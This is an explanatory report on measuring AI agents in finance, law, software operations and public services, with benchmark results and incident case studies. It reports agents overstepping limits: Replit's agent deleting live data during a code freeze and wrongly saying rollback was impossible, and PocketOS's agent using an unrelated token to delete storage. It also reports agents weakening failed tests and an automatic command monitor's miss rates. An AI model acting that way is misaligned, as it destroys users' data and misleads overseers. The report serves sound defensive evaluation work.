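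After release, the deployer should follow up with a random sample of patients, including those the agent reassured, to find out who later needed emergency care. The logs alone don't show whether the agent's advice to wait was safe.

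## What matters for agents in finance and law?

In finance and law, it is often someone's job to find an agent's mistakes, whereas a clinic may never learn that its agent gave a patient bad advice. Auditors and regulators review a bank's decisions, and opposing lawyers look up the cases in a brief. Firms in both fields owe their clients legal duties, and one wrong figure or citation can spoil otherwise sound work. A firm may also have to explain years later what its agent did and why.

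Finance agents may move money and handle thousands of similar cases, so a single fault can affect many of them before anyone notices. Legal agents mostly write documents, and their errors tend to surface one at a time in court.

### Exact figures and their sources

A figure in a financial report is right only if its unit, period, company and definition are right. An operating profit of $4.2 billion may be from the wrong year, or may leave out costs that the standard definition includes. A test of numerical accuracy has to specify these details and set a tolerance, which is how far an answer may differ from the reference and still count as correct. A 1% tolerance is reasonable for an estimated growth rate but too loose for a $1 million payment, where it would accept a $10,000 error.

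Traceability is the share of figures that a reviewer can follow back to their source, which is the document, version and table for a reported figure, or the inputs and formula for a calculated one. If an agent writes a memo with 40 figures, and 38 are correct and 30 are traceable, its accuracy is 95% and its traceability is 75%. A reviewer can quickly check the 30 traceable figures but has to redo the research for the other ten, which may include the two incorrect ones.

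*Finance Agent v2*, from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, tests agents on the work of junior financial analysts. The agents answer questions about US companies from public filings, using search tools, a calculator and share prices. Each question has several weighted checks, some of them "dealbreakers". An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, however good the rest is. Vals AI reports a partial-credit score and a stricter one that counts only answers that pass every check.

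In June 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9% on partial credit, and no model passed every check on more than 46% of questions. By the end of August the record was 60.6%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026). Scores varied much more between tasks than between the leading models. The best scores were above 70% for summarising filings and analysing earnings, but only 23% for building financial models and for comparing past takeovers. Errors compound in long calculations. An agent that gets each step right 93% of the time completes only 23% of 20-step calculations without a mistake (0.93²⁰).

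Scores from different versions of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* benchmark aren't comparable. Claude Opus 4.7 led v1.1 with 64.4% in May. Vals AI then wrote harder questions, narrowed the tolerances and changed the grading, so the lower top score in June doesn't mean that models got worse.

The answer key can also be wrong. In one published question, the agent had to determine whether the health insurer Centene owed policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe these rebates if they spend less than a minimum share of their premiums on care. The agent gave the expected spending ratios and answered that Centene as a whole was above the minimum but owed rebates on particular plans, citing more than $200 million set aside for them in each year. It lost points because, according to the key, Centene owed nothing in either year. US rules require insurers to calculate these rebates by state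 and market, so the agent's answer looks better than the key. A firm writing its own test should have a second expert challenge each reference answer.

### Authority to act, and a record of it

The agents in that benchmark only read documents. In January 2026, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* reported that brokerage firms were starting to explore agents that execute trades or look for money laundering. Ruppert is an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. In December 2025, FINRA's annual oversight report discussed the risks of agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

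The *GenAI* section of FINRA's report warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them and that long chains of steps can be hard to audit. It asks firms to consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where a person should oversee it, and how to track and restrict its actions. FINRA's existing rules on supervision, record-keeping and fair dealing apply whatever technology a firm uses.

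As with refunds, the software should cap the total as well as each payment. If an agent makes thousands of payments, the total should be capped per client and per hour, because a misread currency field could produce many wrong payments that are each below the per-payment limit. An agent that prepares payments shouldn't be able to approve them or add new recipients. Purchased software needs the same scrutiny. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* advises firms to ask vendors whether any feature can change internal records or send messages by itself.

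For the audit trail, FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. Some of these records are compulsory. *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) points out that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence or as a communication to retail customers, which firms have to review and keep. A firm can test its trail by choosing 50 past actions at random and asking someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct what the agent saw, what it did and who approved it, without relying only on the agent's own explanation.

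Other regulators emphasize different things. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it didn't plan special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to try to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and monitor whether some groups do worse than others. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines under which financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. None of the three regulators sets a required error rate for agents, so each firm has to choose and defend its own.

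### Suitable advice and fair credit

Advice can be accurate and still wrong for the client. A fund with low fees and good long-term returns is a poor place for a house deposit that the client needs next year. Regulation Best Interest requires US brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* describes the rule as still central to FINRA's oversight.

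To test suitability, a firm can write client profiles and change one fact at a time. A shorter time horizon or a large debt should change the recommendation, but a different name shouldn't. The firm can also count how often the agent recommends something before asking about the client's aims, savings and tolerance for losses. The firm shouldn't grade advice by how the investment performed, since a reckless recommendation can make money.

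Lenders can also use paired cases to test an agent's credit decisions. Suppose a lender gives the agent 500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's ethnicity, and the two applications get different decisions in 30 pairs. If each group gets the worse decision in 15 of those pairs, the agent is inconsistent. If the same group gets the worse decision in 27, the agent is almost certainly treating that group worse.

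Comparing pairs of otherwise identical applications can't reveal discrimination through details that differ between groups in real life, such as postcodes, so the lender also has to compare approval rates and interest rates for real applicants with similar finances. Repayment data are of limited help because the lender never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. US lenders must also give specific reasons for a refusal. If the agent cites high debt, a tester can lower the debt and see whether the decision changes.

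### An anti-money-laundering assistant

Banks have to report suspicious transactions, and their monitoring software typically raises many more false alerts than real ones. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a month, 100 of them about real laundering. An assistant closes the alerts that look innocent and passes the rest to investigators. Each review costs $50, and the bank estimates that a missed case costs $20,000 in fines and further crime. It can choose between two settings:

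| | Cautious | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases missed | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| False alerts passed on | 2,970 of 9,900 (30%) | 495 of 9,900 (5%) |
| Alerts handled correctly | 70% | 95% |
| Cost of reviews | $153,400 | $29,250 |
| Cost of missed cases | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost | $193,400 | $229,250 |

The cautious setting is cheaper, although it handles far fewer alerts correctly. If the estimated cost of a missed case were below about $15,500, the lenient setting would be cheaper. If it were above about $173,000, the bank would do best to have investigators review all 10,000 alerts, assuming they miss nothing. The $50 leaves out the cost to an innocent customer whose account the bank freezes during the investigation.

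Missed cases are hard to count once the assistant is in use. With the lenient setting, it closes 9,415 alerts a month, and only ten of them are real cases. If the bank audits 500 closed alerts at random, it has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The bank can better estimate how many cases the assistant misses by adding known past cases to the stream of alerts, although these won't cover new laundering methods.

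The assistant's written reasons also need checking, for instance with Tookitaki's tests of key amounts, dates and names. A bank that uses an LLM judge for this should compare the judge's assessments with those of its own investigators. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges scored explanations of merchants' risk an average of 0.46 points higher than 26 payments experts did on a ten-point scale.

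### Three ways a citation can be wrong

Lawyers support their arguments by citing statutes and earlier decisions. Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, describes three kinds of AI error in these citations, and each needs its own check.

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look it up in a legal database, and match the name, court and date as well as the reference number |
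| The case exists but doesn't support the claim | Search the decision for any quotation, then have a lawyer compare the cited passage with the claim |
| The case is out of date | On the day of filing, run a citator, a service that shows whether later courts have overturned or limited a decision |

Code can do most of the first check, but even legal databases have made mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the main US legal databases, both briefly included the full text of a decision that ChatGPT had invented. New York lawyers had cited it and other fake decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), and the judge attached it to the ruling as an example. Both databases have also occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same reference number.

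The second check takes the most work because someone has to read the case. The third depends on the dispute as well as today's date. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) lists the right jurisdiction and date among the requirements for legal search. For a contract signed in 2019, the right statute may be the version in force that year.

Even a low error rate per citation can leave errors in many documents. If each citation independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰). Testers should therefore report both the share of citations that are wrong and the share of documents with at least one wrong citation.

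Citation checks also miss anything the brief doesn't cite, such as a binding decision against the client. They don't verify statements of fact either, so those need a separate check against the case file. In a murder appeal in New Mexico, ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

### Tests of legal research tools

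Stanford researchers ran an early test of commercial legal tools in 2024. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, although some providers had advertised hallucination-free citations. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so the rates include more than invented cases. In an earlier study, general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions, according to Stanford HAI. The products have changed since these tests, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

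Vals AI has published two reports on legal products. The first, in February 2025, covered tools from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow on tasks such as summarising documents and marking up contracts, according to LegalTech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The second, *VLAIR* on legal research, tested three specialist products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI on 200 questions about US law. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and clarity 10%.

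The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products, at 80%, but scored six points below their average for its sources. A firm that measured only accuracy would have missed this difference, even though courts check sources.

The lawyers had a lower average score but gave fewer answers that scored zero. Their answers were shorter and often lost points for omissions. For a firm worried about serious errors, the share of answers that score zero is probably a better guide than the average. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such questions.

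These results describe products from July 2025, and the sample was not representative. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so the published scores are probably higher than the market as a whole would get.

### Does professional review make the metrics less urgent?

A lawyer has to sign a brief and answer for its contents, and a brokerage firm has to supervise its agents. If professionals checked everything reliably, a tool's error rate might mainly affect how long the checking took. Court records provide some evidence of how reliable these checks are.

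Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks court decisions worldwide that found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It listed about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Of the 1,492 US cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases there in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

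These counts don't measure how often the tools or the reviews fail, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, and a brief that a lawyer corrected in time never enters the database. More use of AI and closer attention from judges could explain much of the rise. The objection fails outright for people who represent themselves, because no professional reviews their filings.

The individual cases show how review breaks down:

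- **Trust in the tool.** In *Farris*, a federal appeal, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product for lawyers. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.
- **Lack of time.** A Delaware lawyer received a brief with invented authorities at the last minute. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge fined two colleagues but found that all three had broken professional rules.
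- **Superficial correction.** Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing were invented. The lawyer's correction only deleted the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. This happened at a firm with an AI policy, where more than 200 employees had received training, and the lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee.

Among US cases involving lawyers for which Vaquill found a dollar figure, the median penalty was $3,000 and the highest was about $110,000. The client can lose more than the lawyer. One New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

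A lawyer's review is worthwhile even if it misses some errors. Suppose 2% of a tool's citations are wrong and a lawyer catches 90% of the errors. A brief with 30 citations then has a 6% chance of containing an error, compared with 45% without review. But if a better tool halves the error rate to 1% and the lawyer, who now sees fewer errors, catches only 70% of them, the chance rises to 9%. A firm therefore has to measure the tool and the reviewer together.

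### What to require in each field

| | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Main metrics | Accuracy and traceability of figures; suitability in paired client profiles; missed cases and false alerts; differences between groups in credit; share of actions that an outsider can reconstruct | Each citation error separately, per citation and per document; statements of fact that match the case file; binding authorities left out; errors that survive review |
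| Guardrails | Calculations in code; caps per payment, client and hour; separate approval of payments and new recipients; stored inputs, tool calls and model versions | Automatic lookup of every citation and quotation; a citator check on the day of filing; a named lawyer who has opened every source |
| Hard gate: no test case in which... | money moves without authority or above a cap; a payment or trade leaves no complete record; the agent gives personal advice without the required facts about the client | a document reaches a court or client with an invented case, quotation or piece of evidence; one client's confidential material appears in another's document |

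The hard gates cover failures that fixed code or a simple comparison can mostly prevent and that are hard to excuse afterwards. Missed laundering cases and unsupported legal claims need strict targets instead, because no bank catches every launderer and competent lawyers can disagree about what a decision stands for. Before release, the lender should investigate any consistent difference in outcomes between otherwise identical applicants, even if the overall approval rates look fair.

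A record of which passages the agent drafted and who checked them also helps when an error gets through. In two of the federal appeals that Vaquill describes, the judges wrote that the lawyers would or might have received lighter sanctions if they had been more open. A law firm can test whether its reviewers open the sources by planting a few false citations in internal drafts, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing any they miss before filing.

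## What matters for agents that write software and run computer systems?

Programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, which lawyers can't do with a brief. Software teams also keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo most of an agent's errors in a test copy within minutes. But in production, the live system that holds customers' data and serves their requests, a single command can delete years of records.

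The most important metrics therefore depend on where the agent runs. In an isolated copy with no real data, a team can judge the agent mainly by its finished work. Once the agent's changes go into shared code, colleagues have to read and maintain them, so review time matters too. On a live system, the agent's actions along the way can matter more than whether it finishes the task, because finishing doesn't make up for a lost database.

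### Passing tests

A software test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, grades agents with such tests. Each task starts from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests then grade its change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others already passed and should still pass. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

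A team also needs to know whether it would want the code. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) to review 296 changes by agents. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the changes in the main analysis had passed the SWE-bench tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them.

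Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing changes. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem.

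The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks, but they ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. Newer models may do better, so the study is best read as evidence that code can pass tests without being acceptable to maintainers.

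Three other problems can get past the tests:

- **Security flaws.** A login page can handle every password in the tests correctly and still let in an attacker who types a specially written username. A team can scan each change for exposed passwords and vulnerable libraries, and have a security specialist attack a sample.
- **Edits beyond the request.** An agent that fixes a date format may also rewrite three unrelated files. Code can compare the changed files and the number of changed lines with limits set for the task.
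- **Altered tests.** SWE-bench hides its tests, but in a company's own code the agent can usually edit them. Some of the agents in τ^τ-Bench weakened tests that they had failed. A team can prevent this from affecting the grade by running the original tests from a copy the agent can't change.

An agent's new tests need checking as well. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, run them on the old code, where they should fail. This catches tests that always pass, but it can't prove that a test is good, because a test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code whatever else it checks.

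### SWE-bench and its successors in late 2026

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by experts, in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed, and found that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required a particular function name that was missing from the task description. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of certain tasks, which suggests that their training data included those tasks.

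OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound and the 80.3% score is right, at least 10% of all the tasks were broken ones that the best model still passed. Some tests are too weak to detect an incomplete fix, so part of that score may come from incomplete fixes.

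Newer benchmarks grade more than correctness:

| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | Passing hidden tests | 80.9% by February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Passing hidden tests on longer tasks | 80.3% |
| FrontierCode (June 2026) | Meeting every requirement a maintainer would insist on, then style and readability | 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 13.4% on the hardest 50 |
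| ExpertCrowd-SWE (November 2026) | Weighted criteria, with some failures that rule out acceptance | 67.3% |

FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Their essential requirements are hard gates, so a change that fails any of them scores zero. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 produced the right warning messages, but in a way that a later edit could easily break. With only correctness tests, the change would have passed. However, Lu and colleagues don't include security among the six qualities they grade, and their employer, Cognition, sells a coding agent. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) also combines correctness with measures of how well a change fits the project's practices.

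*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran each of seven recent models five times on 100 tasks from 87 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 67.3% to 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Pigott selected tasks that were hard for current models, so the scores don't estimate success on ordinary work.

A company can copy Pigott's checks on the grader. The reference solution has to score 100% and the unchanged code 0%, and nearly half the tasks include alternative, lazy or deliberately deceptive solutions that the grader must classify correctly. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every public ranking should come with audit results, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Until then, a team will learn more by testing agents on 50 of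 its own recent code changes than from one agent's small lead on a public ranking.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit.

1. Lemkin declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing.
2. The agent, which was supposed to be working on the development version, deleted data from the live database.
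3. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone.
4. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, as Vanlightly recounts.

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. According to The Stack, Masad also said that backups existed and that users could restore a whole project with one click. SaaStr's analysis found that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain its wrong advice.

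A separate database login for development or a freeze that removed the agent's write permission would have stopped the deletion, but the actual freeze was only an instruction to the model. Replit could have found this weakness by declaring a freeze in a copy of the system, giving the agent tasks that tempted it to make changes, and counting its attempts to write to the "live" database. In a second test, Replit could have deleted some data and measured how often the agent guided the user to a successful rollback.

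### The DataTalks.Club deletion

A case from February 2026 is unusually well documented because Alexey Grigorev, the owner, published a timeline. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose online courses kept 2.5 years of students' work in one database. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how Grigorev used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform relies on a "state file", which lists what it manages.

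1. Claude advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform. Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. At about 10 pm on 26 February, Grigorev started the move on a new computer and forgot the state file. Without it, Terraform began to create duplicates of everything.
3. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
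4. Grigorev then copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
5. The agent said that deleting through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler", and Grigorev let it continue. At about 11 pm, the command deleted the live database, the network and the servers.
6. The automatic backups vanished with the database. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

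Deletion protection on the database would have blocked the command, as long as the agent couldn't switch it off. A simple request for approval might not have helped, because Grigorev read the agent's proposal and found it reasonable. A confirmation that listed the course database among the things to delete would have been more likely to prevent the deletion. Backups outside Terraform's control would have shortened the outage, though they wouldn't have prevented the deletion.

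If Grigorev had run a recovery drill beforehand, deleting a complete copy of the platform and trying to restore it, the drill would have revealed the missing backups. Software now restores the latest backup every night and runs a query on it, and Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

Two months later, a coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, without anybody seeing the command first. Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a login problem in a test environment, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions, which a least-privilege test would have revealed. The backups were in the same volume, and the newest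 one elsewhere was three months old. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, and that the company has since extended this to the route the agent used.

Crane quotes the agent's written "confession" at length, and Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent said it had "panicked". Like any reasoning a model writes out, these explanations are weak evidence of the cause. The logs and the token's permissions are more useful.

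### Measures for live operations

Five measures would have covered most of what went wrong:

- **Destructive acts per thousand tasks** = unauthorised deletions or overwrites that are hard to undo ÷ tasks × 1,000
- **Acts outside the task** = tasks in which the agent used or changed something it didn't need ÷ all tasks
- **Rollback success** = drills that fully restored the system and its data ÷ all drills
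- **Time to recovery** = time from the damage until the system works again
- **Unread approvals** = requests that people approve without reading ÷ all requests approved

Suppose an operations agent does 2,000 tasks in a copy of the system and attempts six destructive acts, of which the software blocks five. That is 3 attempts and 0.5 completed acts per thousand tasks. A team needs both figures because the first measures the agent alone, while the second also reflects the software that blocks it. If all six attempts occurred in the 200 tasks that involved cleaning up old files, the rate for those tasks is 30 attempts per thousand. The team could assign those tasks to people and let the agent do the rest.

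These counts should include actions that turned out to be harmless. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control. A tester who checked only whether billing access worked would have missed this. The test should also measure what the agent does rather than whether it mentions a danger, because Shang and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a risk and acted unsafely anyway.

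Recovery drills need to check the restored data. Grigorev's nightly query shows that the database opens, but not that it contains yesterday's records. Railway recommends comparing the row count with the live database's, looking at recent entries, and recording how long the restore took and how old the backup was. A fast restore from its old backup still left PocketOS without three months of bookings.

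### Do people read approval requests?

Either a person or a second model can check an agent's commands before they run. Claude Code originally asked the user before every file change and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. It now offers an automatic check, in which a second model reads each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with usage data: users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

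Most of those requests were probably safe, so to test whether people were reading them, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 professional testers and show each of them one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

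People caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so also requiring human approval would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose customers depend on the database. It is harder to explain the decline during a session this way, and the study of code reviewers also found that their comments became rarer over time.

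Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, and the figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how much of the difference the check caused.

Published error rates for the check vary widely. gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's figures from March. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test on 128 operations scenarios that varied in how clear the request was and how much damage a mistake could do.

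| Test of the automatic check | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls (March 2026) | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far (March) | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (March) | 5.7% | – |
| Planted dangerous commands (August) | 11% | – |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements (August) | 7% | – |
| Operations scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 19.8% |

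The check did well on plainly dangerous commands but badly when the main question was how much the user had authorised. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, and Anthropic's August post gives no false alarm rate. A team whose engineers write short requests such as "clean up the old servers" should test the check on such requests, since the lower miss rates probably don't apply to them.

Frequent approval requests seem to be a poor safeguard, but that isn't a reason to remove human approval altogether. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives users more to judge, and they see fewer plans than permission requests. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that an early system at the self-driving company Nuro automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.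 At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would interrupt someone about 20 times. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Requirements for a coding assistant and an operations agent

| | Coding assistant | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main metrics | Share of changes that maintainers accept; review time; edits beyond the request; new security flaws; damage to existing functions | Attempted and completed destructive acts per thousand tasks; acts outside the task; rollback success; time to recovery and age of the restored data; planted requests that reviewers approve |
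| Guardrails | An isolated copy without live passwords; original tests that the agent can't edit; security scans; a person who accepts each change | A separate, limited login for each environment; deletion protection that the agent can't remove; delayed deletion; backups under a different account; approval of plans that name what will be deleted |
| Hard gate: no test case in which... | the agent reaches live data; it weakens an existing test to make its change pass; it puts a password in shared code | it deletes live data without approval of that exact deletion; it uses a login meant for something else; it disables a backup or safeguard |

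Code quality should have a target rather than a hard gate, because METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. A reasonable target is that reviewing and correcting the assistant's changes takes clearly less time than writing them from scratch. The assistant's hard gates cover failures that software can mostly detect, but a person has to decide whether an edited test reflects a requested change in behaviour.

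For the operations agent, fixed rules should cover the most damaging commands, because even a 7% miss rate is too high when a miss could delete a live database. In Claude Code, rules that always block a command or always ask a person take effect before the automatic check, according to Anthropic's documentation. The always-ask list should be short enough that people still read the requests, and the team can check whether they do by planting test requests. A new operations agent can start with permission only to read the live system and propose plans. The team can then let it make one kind of change at a time, beginning with kinds that have already been reversed in a drill.

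## What matters for agents in public services, education and hiring?

An agent's mistakes in public services, education and hiring can be impossible to reverse, whereas a software team can restore a deleted database from a backup. A family may miss the deadline to claim a benefit, a pupil may learn little for a year, or a job may go to someone else. The EU's AI Act classes many uses in all three fields as high-risk.

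People who deal with agents in these fields can rarely go elsewhere. A country has one tax office, a school chooses its pupils' tutoring software, and applicants have no say in how an employer screens them. A benefits office that treats people badly therefore doesn't get the warning that a shop would get from lost sales.

The harm can also fall mostly on one group. Suppose a government assistant is right 96% of the time in the main languages and 70% of the time in all others, which account for 8% of questions. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but people who use the other languages get a wrong answer 30% of the time.

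### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions using information from more than 2,000 city web pages. When journalists tested it in March 2024, it said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) explains that the law forbids all three, with rare exceptions for landlords.

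Mistakes like these mainly hurt people who never used the chatbot. An employer who is told he can take his workers' tips may give the answer five stars, so user ratings are a poor check on legal correctness. It is better to have lawyers write questions with settled answers and to ask each one both as the employer and as the waiter. Testers should also repeat the questions. A tenants' lawyer who asked whether tenants can withhold rent if a landlord doesn't make repairs got a flat "no". When the journalists later asked, they got very different answers, perhaps because the city was changing the system.

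The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The journalists then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said yes. A warning like this doesn't make the answers more accurate, and it expects users to check them against rules they came to the chatbot to learn.

The city later improved some answers and seems to have limited the chatbot to fewer kinds of questions. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", estimated its cost at around half a million dollars and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

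### GOV.UK Chat

Britain's Government Digital Service built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and launched it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. In between, it ran two public pilots, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the app with 641. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the results.

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90%, up from 76% in the earliest benchmark | Answers that meet every standard for published guidance, as judged by experts and automated tools |
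| Answer rate | 88% | In-scope questions that get an answer |
| Manipulation | None of 508 attempts succeeded | Known attempts to get an inappropriate or harmful reply |
| Speed | 10.7 seconds | Average time to an answer |
| Users' opinion | 73% found it useful, 64% were satisfied | A survey of app users |

Accuracy and the answer rate need to be read together. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions that got an answer, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. An incomplete answer is less alarming than a false one, but someone who never hears about a deadline can lose as much as someone who hears the wrong date, so it would help to publish separate figures for incomplete and false answers.

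Some of the other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The app study analysed 45 survey responses, so 73% and 64% correspond to 33 and 29 people. The count of 508 attempts leaves out any successful manipulation that nobody noticed. The 90% is an average across all topics, so it doesn't show whether answers about benefits are as good as answers about driving licences.

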